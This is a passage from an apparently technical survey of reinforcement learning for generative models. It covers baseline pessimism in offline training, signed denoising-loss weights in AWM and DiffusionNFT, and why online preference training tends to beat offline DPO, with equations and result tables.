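Even when the optimal policy is stationary, other policies may fit a limited dataset equally well. Suppose the data contain A and B in their original proportions but no C. The variance of the penalised reward is then zero for any model that makes B 1.36 times as likely as A. Both (0.42, 0.58, 0) and (0.004, 0.006, 0.99) meet this condition. If C were a terrible output, the second model would be terrible too, but we could not detect this from the dataset.

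Lowering the baseline by a positive number δ adds δ times the ordinary likelihood objective, the average log-likelihood of the data. The model that almost always produces C gives A and B about a hundredth of the probability that the other model does, so its average log-likelihood is lower by about log 100, or 4.6. The extra term therefore penalises it for moving probability to outputs that nobody has scored.

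Offline reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of caution pessimism. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, minimising the combined loss is equivalent to choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. Such a function can assign a low reward to an unseen output without contradicting any sample.

Pessimism also weakens the coverage that their guarantees need. They measure coverage with the chi-squared divergence, which for a single decision is

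χ²(π ‖ q) = Σ π(x)²/q(x) − 1.

It is large when a policy π often produces outputs that are rare in the data. For the optimal policy in the running example, it is about 2.7. For a policy that always produces an output with a sampling probability of one in a million, it is almost a million.

With the unshifted group mean, the guarantee depends on the worst such value among all policies the model could represent. One policy that favours a rare, meaningless text is enough to make the guarantee almost useless, even if the optimal policy never produces that text. Lowering the baseline makes the guarantee depend only on the comparison policy. The trained model then does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and the possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

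The shift introduces a distortion, because imitation also pulls A and B toward their proportions in the data. The optimal policy is therefore only approximately stationary. In the theorem, δ is proportional to 1/√n, so with 100 times as many prompts the shift is a tenth as large and the distortion shrinks too.

These guarantees apply to the policy that minimises the loss, which training may not find. They also assume that the available policies include the optimal one, and that any two of them can be blended into a third by multiplying powers of their probabilities. More importantly for AsymRE, Cao and colleagues analysed a version with a KL penalty, while Arnal and colleagues trained without one. The theory gives a reason to expect lowering the baseline to help on old data, but it doesn't prove that the original method is safe or that −0.1 is the right shift.

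## Positive and negative weights on the denoising loss

In a language model, a negative weight lowers the log-probability of a bad answer. Diffusion and flow models are trained on a squared error, so a negative weight on a bad image makes the total loss fall as the network's error on that image grows. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM; Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each image's denoising loss by its advantage, which can be negative. *DiffusionNFT* also produces positive and negative weights, but less directly. Both methods keep the pretraining loss and weight each image, as reward-weighted regression does. But they draw new images throughout training, and their first step on each batch is a policy gradient step, to the extent that the denoising loss can substitute for the log-likelihood.

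### From log-probability to squared error

Let x₀ be a finished image, ε random noise and t a noise level between 0 and 1. A flow model trains on mixtures x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. The network takes x_t and t and outputs v(x_t, t), a prediction of the velocity u = ε − x₀, which points from the image to the noise. The loss is ‖v(x_t, t) − u‖². To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards.

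The policy gradient is the average of A(x₀) ∇log p(x₀) over images from the current model, where A is the advantage. If each noise level has the weight w(t) = (1 − t)/t, the average loss on an image is an upper bound on −log p(x₀), apart from a constant. AWM puts the negative loss in place of the log-likelihood, which gives the update

−A(x₀) ∇[w(t) ‖v(x_t, t) − u‖²],

averaged over images, noise and noise levels. Training therefore reduces the error on images with positive advantages and increases it on the others. Only the finished image enters the formula, so any sampler can produce it.

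This substitution is exact if the model denoises its own images perfectly. The bound differs from log p(x₀) by a KL divergence, which compares the noisy images made by adding noise to x₀ with those the model's random sampler would have passed through to reach x₀. With perfect denoising, the two distributions match and the divergence is zero. Because zero is its minimum, its gradient is also zero, so the bound has the same gradient as log p(x₀).

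A pretrained model should be close to a perfect denoiser of its own images, since they resemble the ones it learned to denoise. This is less true when it samples with guidance, because guided images differ from those the unguided network would produce. Xue and colleagues avoid this by sampling and training without guidance, but their update does not ensure that the network remains a perfect denoiser as training continues.

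### DDPO with a noisier target

The main comparison for both methods is *Flow-GRPO*, which applies DDPO's policy gradient on denoising steps to flow models. A flow model normally generates images deterministically, so its steps have no probabilities to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO makes every step a draw from a Gaussian by adding noise, with a correction that keeps the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. To save computation, it generates images in 10 steps during training, compared with 40 during evaluation.

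Xue and colleagues prove that DDPO also performs a kind of denoising. At noise level t, it trains the network to predict the slightly cleaner image x_s that the sampler drew next. They show that this objective has the same optimum as ordinary denoising, which uses the finished image x₀ as its target. With advantages included, the expected gradients of the two objectives also agree at the start of an update, up to a positive factor for each noise level. For the sampler they analyse, that factor is (1 − t)/t, the same as in the likelihood bound. The proof assumes very small steps and a sampler that exactly reverses the noising process.

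The two targets are equally accurate on average, but x_s includes the random noise from the sampler's last step. Xue and colleagues express the target as a score, the direction in which x_t would become more probable, and find that the noise adds a variance of

(1 − t)² s² / (t² [t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)²])

to each dimension. Suppose pixel values follow a standard bell curve and t = 0.5. The clean target has a variance of 2. With ten equal steps, s is 0.4 and the noisy target has a variance of 5.2. With 40 steps, s is 0.475 and the variance is about 20. Smaller steps provide more targets to average, but the variance of each grows about as fast, so the extra noise doesn't average out.

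Xue and colleagues tested this without rewards by training image models with each kind of target on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, two collections of small images. The models with noisy targets improved more slowly. This supports the variance argument, but it doesn't show how much the variance matters in reinforcement learning, where the rewards also add noise.

### Signed and exponential weights

In the running example, the average reward is 0.6, so A, B and C have advantages of −0.6, 0.4 and 2.4. Because A's advantage is negative, AWM raises the denoising error on A. Classical reward-weighted regression with exponential weights and β = 1 still trains the model to reduce that error, since it gives A, B and C relative weights of 1, 2.7 and 20.

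When the weights are nearly equal, the two methods are more similar than this suggests, because exp(A/β) is then about 1 + A/β. The constant term, 1, corresponds to ordinary training on the model's own images, which has no expected effect if the denoiser is already perfect for those images. The other term, A/β, is AWM's weight divided by β. The methods diverge when the weights vary widely or the denoiser is imperfect.

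Yang and colleagues derive a broader family of non-negative weights,

max(0, 1 + (α − 1)(r − b)/τ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where b is a baseline, τ sets the strength of a penalty for leaving the original model, and α selects the type of penalty. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential. At α = 2 they form a straight line cut off at zero, so an image with a low enough reward drops out of training, whereas AWM would give it a negative weight.

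Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 using the preference model HPSv2 as the reward, then measured how often HPSv2 scored the trained model's image above the original model's. They gave the weighted method 64 new images after every two gradient steps, whereas the early Stable Diffusion comparison had given it no fresh images. The weights rose very steeply with the score, so an image scoring 0.001 above the baseline had about seven times the weight of one at the baseline.

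| Parameters trained | Reward-weighted loss | PPO with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA weights inside the generator | 61% | 90% |
| Small side network, generator frozen | 68% | 70% |

Fresh data and steep weights therefore did not close the gap when LoRA was used. The gap was much smaller with the side network, so the result also depends on which parameters the method can change. As in the DDPO comparison, the methods differ in both the likelihood estimate and the sign of the weights, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

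### Why the error needs a limit

Consider a single noisy image for which the current model predicts a velocity of 1, treating velocities as single numbers. A good image with an advantage of +1 has a target of 2, and a bad image with an advantage of −1 has a target of 0. The average weighted loss is

½(v − 2)² − ½v² = 2 − 2v.

The first step correctly moves v toward 2, but the loss keeps falling past 2. At v = 10, the prediction is far from both targets, yet the loss is lower than at v = 2. If the bad image were the only one, the loss would be −v², and the push away from it would grow with the error. In a language model trained on fixed data, the push against a bad answer instead approaches a constant strength.

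AWM limits this partly by using each batch for only one update. The next batch has new images and new advantages, so an old bad image can't keep pushing the model away. Methods that reuse images can clip the importance ratio, which they estimate as exp(old loss − new loss), so that a bad image stops contributing once its loss has risen far enough. Clipping has no effect in AWM's default setting because every ratio is one when the samples are strictly fresh, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes for GRPO.

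AWM also has a KL term, which it estimates as γ‖v − v_ref‖², where v_ref is the prediction of a reference model. If the reference predicts 1, adding this term to the example gives a minimum at v = 1 + 1/γ, which is 2 when γ = 1. Any positive γ gives a minimum here because the two advantages sum to zero, so the v² terms from the two images cancel. With only the bad image, the total loss is −v² + γ(v − 1)², which has a minimum only if γ is greater than 1.

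Xue and colleagues use γ = 1 and measure advantages in standard deviations, so some images will have advantages below −1. The KL term alone therefore can't guarantee that the loss has a minimum for every noisy image. Their reference is a running average of recent models rather than the starting model, so it limits how fast the model changes more than how far it moves overall. Raising γ to 3 kept training stable but slowed learning and gave worse scores.

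### Mirrored predictions in DiffusionNFT

*DiffusionNFT* changes the loss so that bad images have a finite target too. It first converts each reward to a number r between 0 and 1 by subtracting the prompt's average reward, dividing by a constant Z, clipping the result to between −1 and 1, and rescaling. It treats r as the probability that an image counts as good. In the running example with Z = 2.4, the values are 0.375 for A, 0.583 for B and 1 for C. This splits the original distribution into two halves:

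| | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Good half | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Bad half | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The original model is a mixture of the two halves, so at any noisy image its velocity is a weighted average of theirs. Moving away from the bad half's velocity therefore means moving toward the good half's. The paper proves this and uses it to learn the direction of improvement from both good and bad images.

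The loss for an image with target u is

r‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r)‖v⁻ − u‖²,

where v⁺ = v_old + β(v − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − β(v − v_old). Here v_old is the prediction of the model that drew the images. With β = 1, v⁺ is the current prediction and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of v_old. In the one-number example, v_old is 1 and the bad image's target is 0. The mirrored prediction reaches 0 when the model itself predicts 2, and going further raises the loss again. Both terms have non-negative weights, so the loss can never fall below zero.

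With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction is

v = v_old + (2/β) a (v_good − v_old),

where v_good is the velocity for the good half and a is the average r of the images that could have produced the noisy image. With β = 1, this is exactly v_good wherever a is one half. A smaller β moves the prediction further. The experiments use either 1, which was stable, or 0.1, which raised rewards faster.

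Training on the good half alone also has v_good as its target, but it weights every image positively, and it collapsed in the earlier experiment. With the full loss, when v equals v_old, each image's effective weight is proportional to 2r − 1, which is negative for below-average images. The first step of DiffusionNFT is therefore the same as AWM's step with clipped advantages.

### Scores and training time

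Both papers use the rewards from *Flow-GRPO*. GenEval covers the presence, colours and positions of objects, and the reward gives partial credit for a nearly correct count. The text reward divides the number of character edits needed to correct the written text by the text's length and subtracts the result from one, with a minimum of zero. PickScore is a reward model trained on human choices between pairs of images.

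Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. AWM reached 0.985. Xue and colleagues report that AWM matched Flow-GRPO's score with 16.5 times less GPU time, although one of their figure captions gives a factor of 8. They also trained FLUX, a larger open image model. The next table gives the score and GPU hours for Flow-GRPO and for two points in AWM's training.

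| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM at a similar score | AWM after longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.89 in 416 hours | 0.92 in 22 hours | 0.96 in 58 hours |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 in 956 hours | 23.11 in 28 hours | 24.03 in 992 hours |
| FLUX, text | 0.95 in 344 hours | 0.95 in 40 hours | 0.99 in 147 hours |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 in 339 hours | 23.08 in 50 hours | 23.18 in 78 hours |

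DiffusionNFT started from the same Stable Diffusion model without guidance and reached a GenEval score of 0.98 within about 1,000 steps. Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps and guidance to reach 0.95. Across four rewards trained one at a time, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

The paper also compares one model trained on five rewards with three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on a single reward. None of them was trained on ImageReward.

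| Model | GenEval | Text | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on text | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 1.49 |

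The time savings reflect more than a less noisy target. Neither AWM nor DiffusionNFT uses guidance, which requires a second network evaluation at every step, and both can use more efficient samplers. *DiffusionNFT* found that deterministic samplers gave better results than random ones, while Xue and colleagues found almost no difference for AWM.

AWM does less well in a later comparison, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which lists scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on a text reward combined with three image-quality rewards. AWM scored 0.80 on text, compared with 0.92 for Flow-GRPO and 0.93 for DiffusionNFT. Its ImageReward score was −0.13, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. These scores come from an earlier paper in which some of the same researchers proposed a competing method, and AWM's own tests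 used single rewards rather than a mixture. Still, AWM's advantage seems to depend on the setup.

### One regression with different anchors

The velocity-matching paper also shows how closely the two methods are related. It proposes reward-based velocity matching (RVM), whose loss for each image is

½ρ‖v − u‖² + ½γ‖v − v_anchor‖²,

where ρ is a signed weight based on the reward and v_anchor is the prediction of an earlier or original model. Choi and colleagues prove that AWM with fresh samples has the same gradient as RVM with a constant γ, up to the scale of the loss. DiffusionNFT's loss, divided by 2β, equals RVM's apart from a constant if ρ = 2r − 1 and γ = β − ρ.

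The formula shows that DiffusionNFT's ρ and anchor strength γ always add up to β, so the loss has a finite minimum for every image, even when one of the weights is negative. For the worst images, ρ is −1 and γ is β + 1. For the best images, γ is smaller, and at β = 0.1 it becomes negative. AWM's constant γ doesn't guarantee a finite minimum. The theorem compares gradients on given samples and doesn't prove that any of these methods follows the exact policy gradient or improves the reward.

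Negative weights can work without the anchor, at least for a short run on fresh samples. RVM's main video experiments omitted it and ran for 90 rounds, drawing new videos in each. On Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, RVM scored 84.1 on VBench, which measures video quality and fidelity to the prompt. DiffusionNFT scored 83.0 and Flow-GRPO 75.9, while the original model scored 76.0 without guidance and 83.1 with it. On a model that animates still images, RVM and DiffusionNFT differed by only 0.1 points.

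*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar regression for DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO, but notes that DiffusionNFT doesn't fit it exactly. The regression target is the original model's score plus a correction toward noisy images that are likely to lead to high rewards. The exact correction is intractable, so policy gradient methods estimate it by multiplying the final reward by the random noise added at a step. This reinforces noise that tends to precede high rewards.

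By their analysis, this estimate is unbiased but becomes less reliable as the image gets cleaner. Methods that differentiate the reward model give estimates that vary less but can be badly biased when the image is still mostly noise. Lee and colleagues therefore redistributed the computation across noise levels and reached a GenEval score of 0.97. They estimate that this took a fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, an improved version of Flow-GRPO.

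### Departing from the likelihood

The denoising loss is a bound on the likelihood when it is weighted by (1 − t)/t, which is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. Xue and colleagues found that AWM worked better with w(t) = 1 or w(t) = t, and used w(t) = t in their main experiments. That weight is nine times as large at t = 0.9, the noisier level, as at t = 0.1. With it, the update is not the gradient of the likelihood bound, even for a model that denoises its own images perfectly.

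Experiments in *DiffusionNFT* support the same departure. Training was more stable when noisier images had more weight, and collapsed when the weight was 1 − t. Xue and colleagues point out that likelihood and visual quality are known to differ in diffusion models. Fine detail can greatly affect an image's likelihood while having little effect on whether it shows three foxes or two.

*Timestep Weighting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers often choose these weights without realising it. A network's velocity prediction also implies predictions of the clean image and the noise. Measuring the squared error on the clean image multiplies the velocity loss by t², and measuring it on the noise multiplies it by (1 − t)². *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* measured the error on the noise and reported unstable image training. In small-scale tests, Ma and colleagues found that switching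 from velocity weights to clean-image weights greatly reduced this kind of instability for several rewards.

If a network could fit every noise level separately, any positive weights on those levels would give the same best fit, so the weights wouldn't change which distribution the reward favours. But a real network shares its parameters across noise levels and trains for a limited number of steps, so the weights affect which errors it corrects first and which corrections interfere with others.

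Ma and colleagues tested this on a small generator of 32-by-32-pixel images with six rewards. Rewards for recognisable cars generally worked best with more weight on high noise levels, where the overall content of an image takes shape. Rewards for edge patterns or for a handwritten seven worked better with weights closer to t². Moving the emphasis from high to low noise during training beat the best fixed weights on three rewards. Three of four robot-control tasks learned from scratch worked best with more emphasis on high noise than the default, and the fourth with the default or slightly less. The best weights therefore depend on the reward and the stage of training, which a fixed likelihood bound can't reflect.

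Reusing images introduces another departure, because the method must estimate an importance ratio from losses at a few random noise levels. Even if the estimated difference in losses is correct on average, its exponential generally isn't. For example, if the true difference is zero and the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average estimated ratio is about 1.65 instead of 1. Ma and colleagues compute the old and new losses with the same noise to make the estimate less variable, and clip the difference before taking the exponential. Xue and colleagues also tried drawing images from a running average of the model and correcting with estimated ratios. This was competitive, but fresh samples with a single update per batch gave a slightly higher GenEval score.

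## Preference data used offline and online

A developer who has collected human comparisons between pairs of responses can fit the language model to them directly, or train a reward model on them and then train the language model online against the reward model's scores. Online training usually gives the better model, even though the reward model holds no information that the comparisons lack and people don't judge the responses that the language model writes during training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods lead to the same model under certain conditions, and weigh six explanations of why they don't in practice.

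### DPO as a fit to comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known way to fit a model directly to comparisons. It starts from the policy that maximises expected reward with a KL penalty, p(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where q is the starting model. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β log(p(x)/q(x)) + β log Z.

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward function, and we can compute that function, called the implicit reward, from the policy's own probabilities. Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. If human choices follow the logistic formula from the first section, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

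σ(m), with m = β log(p(x)/q(x)) − β log(p(y)/q(y)) and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m).

DPO adjusts p to maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices under this formula, without a separate reward model or any sampling.

In the running example, the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1 and unlimited comparisons, DPO multiplies the odds of B against A by e and the odds of C against B by e². This changes the starting model's probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.175, 0.238, 0.587), which is also the optimum of KL-penalised online training.

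For one comparison that x won, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

β σ(−m) (∇log p(x) − ∇log p(y)).

DPO gives the preferred response a positive weight and the rejected one an equal negative weight, and both weights shrink toward zero as the model learns to separate the two responses. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the responses, training can fit a comparison by lowering the probability of both, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further.

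### When both routes give the same model

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score. Swamy and colleagues prove that training with a reward model gives the same policy as the direct fit, however few comparisons there are, if two conditions hold. The reward models a developer could train must form exactly the same set of functions as the implicit rewards of the available policies, and every optimisation must be exact.

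The proof first shows that the fitted reward model equals the implicit reward of the directly fitted policy, because both methods maximise the same likelihood over the same set of functions. The online stage then searches for the optimal policy for that reward, which is the directly fitted policy. The simplest version of the theorem replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. The version with a starting model also requires the available policies to include the best fits.

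*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when these sets are too limited, still assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent people's true preferences but no available policy is optimal, two-stage training finds the best available policy, while DPO may not. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. If both are equally limited, the two methods perform equally well, and a version of DPO trained on human comparisons of its own new responses can beat both.

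### The gap on summaries

Swamy and colleagues looked for a gap under conditions as close to the theorem's as they could make them. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise forum posts. They started the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint and trained both on the same set of about 93,000 comparisons. They used DPO with the same settings for both offline and online training.

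In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The policy generated all the summaries before the update began, so "online" here means refreshing the data once rather than sampling continuously.

With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO. The gap stayed about the same when both methods used smaller fractions of the comparisons. An online round also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, and a second offline pass over the comparisons didn't match that improvement. Both online runs took as many gradient steps as their offline counterparts, so extra training doesn't explain the difference.

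New samples might make the optimisation easier even if they add no information, just as extra filled-in cells make a sudoku easier to solve. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the online training set with posts from another dataset, but the win rate barely changed.

They also tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. The original comparisons included summaries from many sources, so they replaced these with pairs written only by the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. An online round on top of offline DPO still helped, so online training's advantage doesn't require varied data. But a first round of online DPO from the starting model now only matched offline DPO. Because the offline data now also came from the model being trained, this suggests that the source of the samples matters too.

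Another possibility is that a separate reward model generalises better to unfamiliar responses than an implicit reward does. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, a reward model built from a policy's log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons best, and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. They ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many new summaries. The ordinary reward model was therefore already better on familiar data, but the comparison does not explain why.

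### Judging as the simpler task

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where checking that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a language model's probability for the next token must reflect the quality of everything that could follow it, whereas a reward model scores the finished text.

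This can matter even when the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size, because neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. There may be enough comparisons to find a good, simple reward model but too few to determine a good policy directly. Online training searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage training gives the maximum-likelihood policy within this smaller set, provided the online stage can reach the optimum for its reward model. They know of no practical way to restrict DPO to the same set.

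Shi and colleagues quantify the saving in a constructed case where the true reward depends on only k of a response's d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model restricted to k features can reduce the error to about k log d / n. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, the second expression is about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. A more practical way to favour few features guarantees only that the error shrinks with the square root of k log d / n.

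On the summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several candidates about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This fits the idea that judging summaries is simple. Swamy and colleagues then tried to eliminate the gap between online and offline DPO. On two-word summaries, online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary, it didn't improve at all. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

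Both results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. And a reward model that isn't given the human summary may predict ROUGE-L too inaccurately to help any online method.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one version of this account, in which implicit rewards are worse for judging responses because the model must also learn to generate good ones. They prove that it need not. A model can score correct answers at least δ above wrong ones while its total probability of generating a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = β, a probability of one in a billion could stay below three in a billion.

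This was tested on finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is much harder than checking one. A one-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward never generated a correct route, but it judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on particular words. Raising a response's implicit reward can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. In their tests, implicit rewards did worse on paraphrased and translated responses but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The result with routes still doesn't support using DPO to train a model to generate responses, because it shows that a model can fit comparisons almost perfectly and be unable to produce the responses it scores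 highest.

### Responses the comparisons don't cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) attribute the advantage of online methods to where each method applies its KL penalty. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so it does not directly restrain the probability of any other response. In the earlier example, where the dataset contains A and B but not C, a policy that produces C 99% of the time can fit the comparisons as well as one that never does, even if C is garbled text that the starting model produces once in a million draws.

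Online training with a KL penalty would not favour the policy that nearly always produces C, because its KL divergence from the starting model is about 13.6. If all scores lie between −3 and 3, no policy's average score can be more than 6 points above that of the starting model, which has no penalty. With β = 1, the optimal policy's divergence therefore can't exceed 6. Even if the reward model mistakenly gave C the top score of 3, the optimal policy would produce it only about once in 80,000 draws.

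Song and colleagues turn this into a guarantee, assuming that the fitted reward, explicit or implicit, is accurate on average for the starting model's responses. DPO then needs a starting model that covers every policy the training might reach, meaning that no response is vastly more likely under one of those policies than under the starting model. Two-stage training needs this coverage only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model. The result depends on the reward model's scores being bounded, which developers often ensure by clipping or normalising them. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound. Cao and colleagues showed that lowering the baseline is another way to avoid the need to cover every policy.

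Song and colleagues also built HyPO, a hybrid that adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on the model's fresh responses, which need no labels. On the summary task, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Fresh samples can therefore help without new labels, though HyPO's win rate was below that reported elsewhere for PPO.

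Swamy and colleagues take this remaining difference as evidence that weak regularisation isn't the whole explanation. They also point out that their offline and online runs used the same regulariser, but this argument is less conclusive because DPO regularises only on its training responses. In the online runs, the current model generated those responses, so the same loss regularised the model on different responses than in the offline runs.

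### The same loss with fresh and stored responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the role of sampling more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, a method related to DPO that pushes the difference between two responses' log-probability ratios toward a fixed target. The offline runs took pairs of responses from a dataset, while the online runs sampled them from the current model and used a learned preference model to choose the preferred one. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced the human judge, and the policies had 770 million parameters.

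Across four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online runs generally had higher win rates than the offline runs at the same KL divergence. Their best win rates were also higher, even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness.

To test whether a wider range of responses explained the online runs' advantage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, while shuffling them keeps the same data but means the responses no longer match the model's stage of training. On three of the four datasets, the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses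 only had to come from a model fairly close to the current one.

Better responses didn't help offline training much either. Pairs from the finished online model, which had a very high win rate, improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model.

But the result depended on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained only on the winner of each pair, the shuffled data did about as well as online training. For this method, which is reward-weighted likelihood training with a binary weight, having the right responses in the data seemed to be enough. In the original experiment, the shuffled pairs also came closer to online results on two of three datasets when the policy was larger.

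The offline models chose correctly between stored responses 60% to 70% of the time. The online models did so less than 50% of the time but wrote better responses. Every method lowered the probability of the winning responses in the dataset, and offline training lowered it most. The DPO and IPO gradients can lower this probability because they depend only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, relative to the reference model.

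Song and colleagues show that such a fall can be useful. Suppose a model starts with three equally likely responses, and its parameters place the second halfway between the other two. If people prefer the second to the first, training on that preference also raises the probability of the third, which nobody compared. The probabilities might go from one third each to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both responses in the data have become less likely, which helps if the third is better still but does harm otherwise. Online training would soon produce the third response and have it scored.

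### Refreshing every hundred steps

Later experiments suggest that occasionally refreshing the copy of the model that writes the responses can be enough. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated this copy to match the model in training. A checker scored the mathematics answers, and an existing reward model scored responses to user requests. The table shows accuracy on mathematics and two measures of response quality as judged by GPT-4.

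| Training | Steps between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Partly online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Partly online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps matched fully online training, and the differences among the refreshed runs are within the reported error. On user requests, refreshing every 10 steps achieved nearly all of the gain from fully online training. With GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO scored 38.3% on AlpacaEval and online DPO scored 60.1%, a smaller but still large gap.

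In this experiment, the offline runs also learned from the starting model's own responses, scored by the same reward model or checker as in the online runs. Both sides therefore had a simple judge, so the difference comes from scoring new responses as the model changes. However, these judges added information from outside the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't directly replicate the puzzle.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of DPO, using a preference model trained on the offline comparisons, consistently beat offline DPO. It proposes DP3O, an offline method that also uses an explicit preference model, to gain some of the same advantages.

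Offline training remains attractive where sampling takes a lot of compute. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent for long research tasks with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The agent's starting model produced several attempts at each task, a language model scored them, and the two best and two worst formed four pairs. The pairs are therefore close to the model at the start of training, as was the data that worked best offline for Tang and colleagues.

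### Which explanations can hold together

The shuffling experiment does not rule out the coverage explanation. Tang and colleagues trained offline on the same responses as an online run, in shuffled order, but the guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover every policy DPO could reach, including ones the online run never approached. Shuffled data can leave those policies as unrestrained as before.

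A simple reward model and fresh sampling are also compatible, and may depend on each other. A reward model that has learned a simple rule can usefully score responses that no person compared, but it affects training only through the responses it is given to score. Sampling from the current language model supplies responses that the model is likely to write. This could still help even though it adds no new information. With unlimited computation, one could work out the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling from the language model, but real training has to learn from a limited number of scored responses.

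The evidence doesn't support any of these as the sole cause. Refreshing the samples helped when offline and online training used the same judge, and HyPO gained from fresh samples without scores. An ordinary reward model also predicted held-out comparisons better than DPO did, before either was tested on new responses. The cause of this last difference is still disputed. Swamy and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of what a policy must represent, and Razin and colleagues attribute it to the policy's dependence on particular words. Testing on paraphrased responses could help separate the two explanations, since rewording a summary changes its words without making it harder to judge.

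## What each method can exploit in a flawed reward model

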